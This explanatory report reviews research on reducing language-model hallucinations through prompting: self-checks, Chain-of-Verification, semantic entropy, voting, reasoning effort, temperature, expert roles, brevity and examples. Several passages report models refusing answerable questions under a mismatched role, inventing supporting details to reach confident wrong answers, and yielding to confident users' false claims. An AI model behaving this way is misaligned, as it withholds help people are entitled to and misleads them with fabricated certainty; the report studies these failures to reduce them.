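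| System | Citation recall | Share of errors that were unsupported claims | Rough share of all sentences with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

The last column estimates the share of sentences with unsupported claims by multiplying the share of sentences that failed by the share of errors that were unsupported claims. The estimate is rough because a sentence can have more than one error. MS-Agent had half the citation recall of AI-Q but probably no more unsupported claims. Some of its reports cited the system's internal notes instead of the original sources, which is useless to a reader but doesn't make the claims false. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Low citation recall alone therefore doesn't show whether a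 report has invented facts or only poor citations.

Hirsch and colleagues then tested a citation instruction on AI-Q by adding one sentence to the main agent's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." On 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%, while the overall report quality score stayed the same. The standard errors for recall were 3.9 and 3.2 points, so the 5.1-point gain could easily be due to chance. Both versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might give a clearer result, but the paper doesn't report one.

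Giving the main agent excerpts copied directly from the sources, instead of notes, worked at least as well and required no new instruction. When Hirsch and colleagues made this change, recall rose to 69.7% and precision to 94.1%. The notes had been the least reliable part of the system, with mistakes in 71% of the sampled sentences, compared with 4% of the excerpts.

The instruction seems to have improved the citations more than the claims. Before the change, about 30% of the main agent's errors in final reports were unsupported claims and 70% were citation problems. Afterward, roughly 40% were unsupported claims and 60% were citation problems. We would expect this shift if the agent had become better at citing what it had read but still added unsupported claims.

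## Can a model find its own errors by reasoning, rechecking or answering several times?

A model can find some of its own errors. Reasoning before answering helps most with questions that combine several facts, and comparing repeated answers exposes made-up details that change from one answer to the next. Neither technique can correct an error the model makes consistently. Turning reasoning on usually makes answers from memory more accurate, but raising the reasoning effort further rarely does. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the extra effort often led to more false answers because models declined to answer less often.

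### Four techniques in the guides

The simplest technique is to have the model reason step by step before it answers. For GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, OpenAI suggests the wording "Think carefully and outline your steps before answering." Its example question is how much gold it would take to coat the Statue of Liberty in a one-millimeter layer. Writing out the steps helps because the model can use the area it has just estimated to work out the volume, and then the weight. Anthropic finds that a general request such as "think thoroughly" often works better than a plan written by the developer.

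This request is less necessary with newer models. Thinking is always on for Claude Fable 5.2, and Claude Opus 5 may refuse a prompt that asks it to write out its reasoning word for word. GPT-5.6 has a "pro mode" that uses more computation on each request, and OpenAI tells developers they don't need to ask the model to "think harder" or generate several candidate answers in this mode.

A self-check is an instruction for the model to review its draft before finishing, usually in the same prompt as the task. A developer can also send the draft back in a second prompt. Anthropic describes this as a chain of three calls, in which Claude writes a draft, reviews it against stated criteria, and revises it. Because the calls are separate, the developer can save each stage and see what the review changed.

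The last technique is to run the same prompt several times and compare the answers. Anthropic doesn't suggest how many answers to collect or how to decide whether two of them agree.

### What OpenAI's self-checks can catch

In their self-check for high-risk GPT-5.2 answers ("high_risk_self_check"), Singh and Okcular tell the model to "soften or qualify" any unsupported number and state its assumptions. They don't tell it to look up the number or delete it. Suppose a draft gives a tenant an unsupported 30-day deadline for an appeal. The model might change this to "typically about 30 days," which sounds less certain but could still make the tenant miss the deadline.

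The GPT-5.4 block "verification_loop" has four checks. For the "correctness" check, the model checks whether the output satisfies every requirement, so a report with all the requested parts could pass even if its dates were wrong. Two other checks cover formatting and permission for actions with outside effects. Only the grounding check concerns facts, and it requires documents or tool results that the model can compare its factual claims with.

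OpenAI recommends adding this loop before raising the reasoning effort, which it calls a "last-mile" setting. It says clearer prompts and light verification can often provide much of the improvement that teams seek from higher effort, but it gives no figures.

### Chain-of-Verification, step by step

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala et al., 2023) tested a more structured self-check that uses only the model's own memory. In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York City.

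1. The model drafts an answer. Its list includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It writes questions that would check the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers each question. Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a new list without Clinton and Bloomberg.

The better versions of the method leave the draft out of the model's context during step 3. If the context includes a draft that lists Clinton among native New Yorkers, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where she was born. It may then treat the repeated mistake as confirmation of the draft.

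The researchers compared several ways of doing this. In the "joint" version, the model writes and answers the questions in one prompt that includes the draft. In the "two-step" version, it answers them in a new prompt without the draft. In the "factored" version, it answers each question in a separate prompt, so a wrong answer to one can't influence the next. "Factor+revise" adds another prompt for each question, in which the model compares the new answer with the draft and flags contradictions.

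The wording of the questions also affects accuracy. On a task that asked for lists, such as Mexican animated horror films, 22% of the names in the factored version's final lists were correct with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question puts the doubtful claim back into the context, and in the paper's examples ChatGPT tended to agree with such claims whether they were true or false.

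### How well Chain-of-Verification worked in 2023

The main tests used Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. The table shows the results for short biographies, which automatic fact-checking software scored.

| Method | Share of facts that were correct | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 |

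Multiplying the two columns gives a rough count of right and wrong facts per biography. Without checking, a biography had about 9.3 right and 7.3 wrong. With factor+revise, it had about 8.8 right and 3.5 wrong, so the method removed about 3.8 wrong facts and 0.5 right ones.

The loss of right answers was larger on lists of people with a given profession and birthplace. The two-step version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but it also cut right names from 0.59 to 0.38. It still removed about eleven wrong names for each right one.

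The method worked because the model was more accurate when answering individual checking questions than when drafting lists. It answered about 70% of the questions correctly, while only about 17% of the names in its original lists were correct. The other 30% of its answers were wrong, and these could lead the check to approve a false name or remove a true one. Perplexity's search product did better than Chain-of-Verification on the rarest facts, which a model is least likely to have learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise warns that the method can confirm wrong answers when it has no external data.

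Simply asking a model to review its answer worked less well in other early research. Jie Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. The first answer stays in the context during that kind of review, as it does in OpenAI's self-checks and Anthropic's review chain. All of these results come from models now several generations old. A current reasoning model may already generate checking questions before it answers, though its earlier guesses remain in the context.

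### Comparing answers by meaning

Software that compares repeated answers has to recognize when two of them mean the same thing. "1932," "in 1932" and "The museum opened in 1932" are different strings of text but the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published a method for this in *Nature*:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
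2. Group the answers by meaning, using a language model to judge whether each one implies the other.
3. Calculate how widely the answers spread across the groups.

The measure of spread is called semantic entropy. If *p*₁ is the share of answers in the first group, *p*₂ the share in the second, and so on, then

semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

If ten answers fall into three groups of 6, 3 and 1, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If all ten answers have the same meaning, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero because ln 1 = 0.

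The table applies this to the museum that opened in 1932 but whose leaflet says 1923.

| Ten answers to "When did the museum open?" | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All say 1932, which is right | 0 |
| All say 1923, which is wrong | 0 |
| Six say 1932, three say 1923 and one says 1930 | 0.90 |
| All ten give different years | 2.30 |

If the model learned the misprinted year in training, it may give 1923 every time and score the same as a model that knows the right year. Low entropy therefore shows that an answer is stable but doesn't show whether it is true. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that the method detects what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. DeepSeek-V3 confabulated when it gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. Those answers would score ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible score for three samples.

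The method also needs some randomness in how the model picks words. At a temperature of zero, a model may give the same year ten times even if it assigns nearly the same probability to another year.

### What repeated answers have achieved

An earlier tool, *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), used the same basic idea. It checks each sentence of a text against other texts the same model wrote for the same prompt, and needs no outside sources or access to the model's internal probabilities. On 238 passages by GPT-3, most of them about people, it detected errors better than a range of other methods. The best version uses a language model for every comparison, which takes a lot of computation.

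*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that, in the original tests, semantic entropy was consistently better at detecting errors than measures that use the probabilities of individual words. Withholding the answers with high entropy made the remaining ones more accurate overall. But semantic entropy only flags an answer as doubtful, so someone still has to find the right one.

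Reasoning can make hallucinations harder to detect. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which step-by-step prompting sometimes made hallucinations less frequent but also hid the cues that many detectors use. A developer who turns reasoning on should therefore retest any hallucination detector.

Newer tests have used majority voting. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) had five models answer each question from memory up to 15 times and kept the most common answer. All five gave fewer false answers, with the rate falling by about 8 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 5 for o3-mini. Accuracy hardly changed for most of the models, and GPT-5 mini gained only about one point on SimpleQA.

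Voting reduced false answers mostly by replacing them with abstentions. Of the false answers by GPT-5 mini that voting removed on SimpleQA, 74% became abstentions and 26% became right answers. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 97% became abstentions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception on one set of questions, where two thirds became right answers.

Voting seems to be a better way to get abstentions than many of the prompts that ask for them, because it removed false answers without a clear loss of right ones. The method in Horokh and Rizzo's notes, in which a model abstains whenever two answers disagree, did reduce accuracy. That rule will often discard a right answer that the model gives eight times out of 15, which a vote can keep. The drawback of voting is that the model has to generate 15 answers instead of one.

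### Does reasoning reduce false answers?

Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased false answers in the Chain-of-Verification study. When Dhuliawala and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for Llama 2 70B Chat, wrong names rose from 3.9 to 8.9 per list, and right names only from 0.55 to 0.75. But that model had no special training in reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues tested models with different amounts of reasoning in experiments from June 2025 to March 2026. None of the models could search. SimpleQA questions ask for single facts, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. FRAMES questions often require combining facts, as in "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" The table shows the percentage of all questions that the models answered correctly and incorrectly, first with little or no reasoning and then with a small amount.

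| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | FRAMES, right | FRAMES, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 14.6 → 64.9 | 10.4 → 15.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 22.0 → 47.1 | 61.9 → 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 16.9 → 32.8 | 25.1 → 25.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 50.4 → 52.8 | 42.0 → 37.1 |

Reasoning increased the share of right answers in every row. The gains were mostly larger on FRAMES, where a model can first recall that Picasso died in 1973 and then look for an album from that year. Reasoning also doubled GPT-5's accuracy on single facts, which is more surprising because there is little to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also finds that reasoning helps models recall facts they have already learned.

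Reasoning had a mixed effect on false answers. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 58% of the SimpleQA questions. With it on, the model answered about 29 more questions per 100, a net increase of about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only when wrong answers do little harm. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 are harder to interpret, because its reasoning prompt also told it to use all its thinking tokens.

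Reasoning can also introduce errors. *Thinking to Recall* collected 100 reasoning traces for each question and used a model with web search to check the facts in them. Among traces for the same question, those that contained a false fact were less likely to end in a right answer, so the difficulty of the question can't explain the difference. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* describes a related failure, in which a model knows a fact but states it wrongly because something earlier in its reasoning misled it.

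### Does more reasoning effort help?

Once a model is reasoning at all, more reasoning effort usually adds little to its accuracy when it answers from memory. Zhao and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of 14 models. At the highest level they tried, o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens as at the lowest, but its accuracy stayed almost the same.

Models often gave more false answers when they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's false-answer rate rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The rate rose by about 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Most models had a prompt telling them to answer only when sure. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't, because that prompt had made them decline more than 80% of the questions.

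The models were mainly answering questions that they had declined at lower reasoning effort. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new false answers on SimpleQA were to such questions. Two models, Grok 3 mini and a version of DeepSeek R1, gave fewer false answers with more reasoning, mostly because they abstained more often. In 93% of the cases where Grok 3 mini stopped giving a false answer on SimpleQA, it abstained instead.

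The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests how a guess can turn into a confident answer. Asked about an award from an AI society, the model first wrote "maybe in 2005" in its reasoning. It then made up supporting details, mentioned a list on the society's website that it couldn't open, and ended up "fairly sure." Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people. In samples from SimpleQA, the wrong final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort but only 17% of the way through at high effort, which left more room to defend it. Made-up support can look convincing to readers too, which is a problem for Anthropic's suggestion to read a summary of Claude's reasoning when an answer looks wrong.

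*HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models' statements against a reference model of a world, found that reasoning had almost no overall effect on how often newer models hallucinated. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% of the questions both with reasoning off and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hallucinated on 7.2% without reasoning and 8.1% at maximum effort, and its rate on questions about causes rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

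OpenAI's guides are consistent with these results. The GPT-5.4 guide warns that higher effort "is not always better," and for GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises retesting low and medium effort before going higher. The GPT-5.6 guide recommends high settings when they measurably improve quality.

Researchers also disagree about whether training a model to reason makes it hallucinate more. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning can reduce hallucinations, while using only one of the two tends to increase them. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 312 papers and company reports, 58 of which they examined for this question. They found no comparison establishing, under matched conditions, that a change had improved a model's reasoning and made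 it less factually reliable, though such a trade-off may still exist.

### Why Anthropic removes self-checks for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* tells developers to delete instructions such as "include a final verification step for any non-trivial task" and "double-check your answer," because Opus 5 already checks its own work. Anthropic writes that removing them saves tokens "with no loss in quality," but gives no figures. The advice also covers software that adds a separate verification step and prompts that have a second agent check the first one's work.

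The exception applies only to Opus 5. For other current Claude models, Anthropic still recommends a self-check and says it works especially well for coding and math, where a model can run a test or redo a calculation. A developer who moves a prompt from Opus 5 to another Claude model may need to restore the self-check. When coding, GPT-6 tends to test small changes more than necessary, so OpenAI similarly suggests repeating tests only after new changes, failures or unresolved concerns.

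Opus 5 checks its own work but still makes factual errors. When Anthropic assessed the model, it found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Opus 5 also hallucinated factual claims slightly more often than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. Anthropic reports that instructions such as "double-check your answer" add cost without improving results. A developer could instead tell the model to say when it is unsure, which addresses the problem more directly, and test whether that works.

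### Why outside evidence is different

A model that checks an answer against its memory is using the same weights that produced the answer. Zhao and colleagues show mathematically why this limits every technique that relies on the model alone. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. Let *A* be the right answer, *M* the trained model, *T* all the text that the model generates while reasoning and rechecking, and *R* its final answer. Then

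*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The final answer can't contain more information about the birthday than the reasoning does, and the reasoning can't contain more than the model learned in training. This holds for a long chain of reasoning, a set of checking questions or a vote among 15 answers.

A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate. With *m* equally likely answers,

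chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*; *M*) + ln 2)/ln *m*.

If the model learned nothing about a birthday, *I*(*A*; *M*) is zero, and with 365 possible dates the lower bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.69/5.90, or about 88%. The actual error rate is higher, because a blind guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. The model can't work out the date by reasoning, but it can avoid a false answer by abstaining.

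The limit doesn't apply when the model has learned the fact but didn't use it in its first answer. Llama 65B could often give a politician's correct birthplace even after listing that person under the wrong one, which is why Chain-of-Verification helped.

Outside evidence can add information that a model's weights lack. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions about obscure facts and found that increasing its reasoning effort helped only when it could use a search tool to find and study new evidence. With search, the extra effort raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the false-answer rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy didn't change and its false-answer rate rose by more than 10 percentage points.

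Running code or looking for a supporting quote in a document also lets the model check its answer against something besides its memory. OpenAI's grounding check works this way when the prompt includes documents. The result then depends on the evidence, and two sources are better than one only if they are independent. For example, a travel website that copied the museum's opening year from the leaflet would also list 1923.

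## Do temperature, roles, brevity and examples affect accuracy?

Changing the temperature or giving the model an expert role usually makes little difference to accuracy, though in one study expert roles lowered it. Instructions to be brief can do more harm. In a 2025 test, they made 11 of 17 models worse at rejecting questions based on false claims. Examples help control the form of an answer, but there is little evidence on whether they reduce false answers. Only the temperature result has clear support from models released in 2026.

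### What lowering the temperature does

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The museum opened in ..." and the right year is 1932. The table shows the probability that the model picks each year at three temperatures, assuming each year is a single word.

| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 (wrong) | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 1932 (right) | 40% | 38% | 0% |
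| 1930 (wrong) | 10% | 2% | 0% |

The standard formula, which appears in *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), amounts to raising each probability to the power of 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared, so 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01. Dividing each of these by their total, 0.42, gives the middle column. At a temperature of zero, the software just picks the most likely word.

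Here the most likely year, 1923, is wrong, so a lower temperature makes the right answer less likely. The model gives the right year, 1932, 40% of the time at a temperature of 1 and never at zero. If the two years' probabilities were swapped, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero would raise the share of right answers from 50% to 100%. *Toward Epistemic Stability* doesn't treat a lower temperature as a way to reduce hallucinations, because changing the temperature can't fix facts that are missing, outdated or wrong in the model's weights.

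Across many questions, a lower temperature should still help a calibrated model a little. Suppose such a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% on every question. At temperature 0, it always gives the most likely answer and is right 50% of the time. At temperature 1, it is right 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 42% of the time. The gain shrinks as the model becomes more confident. With probabilities of 98% and 2%, it is right 98% of the time at temperature 0 and about 96% at temperature 1.

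### Why newer guides leave temperature alone

OpenAI recommends a temperature of zero for most factual tasks, but Google advises leaving Gemini 3 at its default of 1.0, which it says the model's reasoning is optimized for. Google's general guide still suggests lower settings for prompts that need a less open-ended response.

Developers can't set a temperature for GPT-6 models while they reason, and they can't set top_p, a related setting that limits the choice to the most likely words. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so developers can never set a temperature for them. OpenAI doesn't explain these limits. They may exist because a reasoning model can write thousands of words before its answer, and a setting meant to make the answer more consistent would affect all of them.

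### Controlled tests of temperature

The largest of these tests supports some of Google's caution. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs of each configuration. Software generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer to them was fabricated.

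A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in roughly 60% of cases, but higher temperatures reduced fabrication for most models. The museum example suggests one possible reason. If an invented answer is the most likely output and "not in the documents" is the second most likely, a higher temperature will sometimes produce the abstention. With documents totaling about 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate instead rose from 7.7% at a temperature of zero to 9.8% at 1.0.

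Some models also got stuck repeating themselves far more often at a temperature of zero, up to 48 times as often as at 1.0. Google warns of the same problem with Gemini 3, which wasn't in the test.

Temperature had little effect on accuracy. For six models that Roig compares in detail, changing it moved overall accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points, while the best and worst of the 35 models were 72 points apart. The amount of text also mattered more than temperature, with even the lowest fabrication rate nearly tripling between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.

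Temperature made even less difference in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested four open models on the same 1,094 obscure questions at temperatures of 0 and 1, with everything else unchanged. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model, and no change was statistically significant. This is the most up-to-date evidence, because the models include Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, both from 2026.

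*Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that most models' scores barely changed between temperatures of 0 and 1. The exception was Falcon-7B, a small older model, whose score on one dataset fell from 0.60 to 0.47. In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano rewrote personal documents, and software detected 62 errors at a temperature of 0 and 45 at 1. With all the paper's safeguards on, the number of errors rose from 3 to 6. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

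*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) seems to contradict these results. It reports that accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose, and that small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases. But the researchers used only questions that each model had already answered correctly. That leaves out cases like the museum, in which the most likely answer is wrong and a higher temperature can help. The study shows that randomness can turn a right answer into a wrong one, especially in a small model, but it doesn't measure the overall effect on accuracy.

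A low temperature is still useful when a developer needs repeatable output and the model accepts the setting, but a repeatable answer can be wrong.

### Expert roles

A role prompt tells the model who to be, as in "You are an experienced cardiologist." Anthropic recommends setting a role in the system prompt and says even one sentence makes a difference, but the benefit it describes is to Claude's "behavior and tone." Google warns that Gemini 3 sometimes ignores other instructions to stay in its role. For example, a model told to play a salesman who has an answer for everything might ignore an instruction to admit when it doesn't know.

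For the fourth report in their Prompting Science series, researchers at the Wharton School tested whether giving a model a role improves its accuracy. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, they gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another. Expert roles gave no consistent improvement, and matching the role to the subject, such as a physics expert for physics questions, made little difference. Asking a model to answer like a toddler reduced accuracy in four of the six.

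The wrong expert role also made some models decline questions for a supposed lack of expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. These refusals aren't useful because they depend on the assigned role, not on what the model has learned. For example, an assistant told to be a tax adviser could decline an employment question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found roles more harmful. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral 7B was asked how likely two dice are to total at least 3. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one totals less than 3. With a math expert role, it wrongly counted nine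 outcomes below 3.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a role makes a model better at following instructions but worse at recalling facts, though they didn't test this directly. Roles improved the ratings for some tasks that depend on format and style, such as writing and extracting information. For two models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, nearly any role, whatever its subject, helped with reasoning, coding and science, so the extra text may have mattered more than the expertise.

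Xiao, Liu and colleagues also show the trade-off between style and accuracy in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026). They had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without roles, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 |
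| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 |
| Specialist chosen by similarity to the question | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 |

Answers written with a role sounded more expert but were no more accurate. That could be a problem if readers trust technical language more than plain language. Roles worked best for requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology, where answers often gained caveats and structured recommendations. Requests for explanations got better answers without a role.

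These results may not hold for the newest models. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, Hu and colleagues used open models of a similar age, and Knowledge at Wharton doesn't name the six models it describes. It is safest to use a role to set the tone and audience, and to give separate instructions about sources and uncertainty.

### Instructions to be brief

Developers often ask for short answers because they are cheaper, faster and easier to read. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, measured the effect on accuracy with its Phare benchmark. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of 17 models with questions based on satirical articles and other unreliable sources. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the National Rally party wins the elections. No country had such a plan, but in the sample wrong answer, a model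 names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between the Italian and French governments.

The researchers asked such questions with ordinary system prompts, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user," and with versions that added a word like "briefly" or asked for "a few words." Three models graded the answers by majority vote. Asking for brevity significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%.

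In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's summary of the results, Dora (2025) attributes this to good rebuttals usually needing more words. That is plausible for a conspiracy theory, but some corrections are short. If a user asks why the museum closed in 1950 and it never did, "It didn't close" is about as short as an invented reason. The prompt may instead have suggested that the user wanted only a direct answer.

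Phare tested brevity on questions designed to mislead, so the 20% drop doesn't apply to all factual questions. Short answers can be more accurate. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) limited models to 50 words for math and 10 for reading comprehension. On one set of problems, this raised the accuracy of large models from about 40% to 66%. Hakim argues that large models make mistakes by over-explaining.

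But Hakim chose these 115 problems, out of 1,485, because small models had done better on them than large ones. Large models had a lot of room to improve on them and little room to get worse, so the gain across all 1,485 would have been much smaller, and could have been a loss. The limit also didn't close the gap between small and large models on reading comprehension, where a model may need to combine several sentences. Hakim's large models were mostly from 2024 and answered without a separate reasoning stage, whereas a current reasoning model can work through a problem at length and still give a short answer.

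### How to ask for a short answer

OpenAI advises developers moving to GPT-5.6 to check whether instructions such as "Be concise" are still useful, because the model already writes shorter answers than GPT-5.5 and such instructions can make them too short. It recommends controlling the general level of detail with a separate verbosity setting and using the prompt to specify what a short answer must include. In OpenAI's sample, the model keeps the conclusion, the evidence for it, any important caveat and the next step. It cuts introductions, repetition and generic reassurance first.

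This should reduce the problem that Giskard found, because correcting a false premise is an important caveat. A developer could make the rule explicit by adding, "If the question assumes something false, correct it first." Neither OpenAI nor Giskard reports testing such wording.

Anthropic still recommends asking Claude Opus 5 for concise answers, because its replies can run long and lowering its reasoning effort doesn't reliably shorten them. Developers who ask for concise answers should test the prompt on questions with false premises as well as ordinary ones.

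Giskard's second version of Phare covers newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, Berenstein (2025) reports that the newest flagship models were not significantly more factual than those from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims users stated outright, but no better at noticing false assumptions hidden in a question. Berenstein gives no separate results for prompts that ask for brief answers, so it isn't clear whether they still reduce accuracy as much.

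### Users who sound sure of a false claim

Phare also tested how a user's tone affects the answer by putting the same false claim to each model in different ways, from "Could it be true that ..." to "I firmly believe that ..." Confident wording made 10 of the 17 models significantly less likely to reject the claim, and accuracy fell by up to 15%. Dora suggests that training on people's preferences may cause this by rewarding agreeable answers.

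The models that gave in to confident users weren't always the ones affected by brevity:

| | Worse with brief prompts | No significant effect of brief prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Worse with confident users** | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 Max, DeepSeek V3 (original) |
| **No significant effect of confident users** | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

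All three Claude models held up against confident users but did worse with brief prompts, and GPT-4o mini did the reverse, so a developer needs to test for each problem separately. Developers can't choose the user's tone, but they can warn the model that a user's claims may be wrong. With a similar warning in the Mount Sinai study, GPT-5 accepted far fewer false details, though that test didn't vary how confident the user sounded.

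### Examples

Few-shot prompting means including a few examples of inputs and good outputs in the prompt. Google recommends always doing this, mostly to control format, phrasing and scope, and says specific, varied examples can also improve accuracy. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and says they also improve accuracy. It advises choosing examples that resemble real use and cover unusual cases.

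A demonstration by Google shows that examples can change a model's answer without making it more accurate. The model has to choose the better of two true explanations of how snow forms, one detailed and one short. It picks the detailed one when given no examples, and the short one after two examples that favor short explanations.

Examples help most with accuracy when they show a method the model can reuse. Worked solutions, for instance, helped early models solve math problems more accurately. Examples can't supply missing facts, so an example about one museum won't give the model another museum's opening date.

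OpenAI is more selective about examples. For GPT-5.6, it advises keeping those that express a product requirement or fix a measured problem. It reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding-agent tests. Its advice on leaner prompts also covers repeated instructions and tool descriptions, so the gain doesn't show that removing examples helped.

A developer who wants the model to abstain could include an example whose correct answer is "unknown." Suppose a prompt for reading invoices has three examples, all with due dates. The model may learn to always fill in a date, even when an invoice doesn't have one. Adding an example with no due date and the output "unknown" would show the model what to do in that case.

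None of the three companies' guides reports a test of this, so its effect on abstention is uncertain. Google warns that a model can follow examples too closely if there are too many, so a prompt in which most examples end in "unknown" might lead the model to leave out dates that are on the page. The example is likely to work better for invoices than for questions answered from memory, because the model can check whether a date is on the page but may not detect that it never learned a fact.

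### Capital letters and strong language

Anthropic advises toning down phrases such as "CRITICAL: You MUST" for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which respond more strongly to system prompts than earlier models do. It also recommends giving a reason for an instruction. In its example, "NEVER use ellipses" works less well than explaining that software will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. Claude can then apply the reason to cases the rule doesn't mention.

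The same approach could work for accuracy. A developer of a pharmacy assistant might replace "NEVER guess a dose" with "Patients may act on a dose without checking it, so give one only if the leaflet states it." The second version gives the model a condition it can check, and the reason might also make the model more careful when it tells patients how often to take the drug.

Schmid (2025) similarly writes in *Gemini 3 Prompting*, based on personal experience with the model, that Gemini 3 "favors directness over persuasion." Neither Schmid nor Anthropic reports how the strength of the wording affects the rate of false answers.

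## How are agents that search and use tools told to stay accurate?

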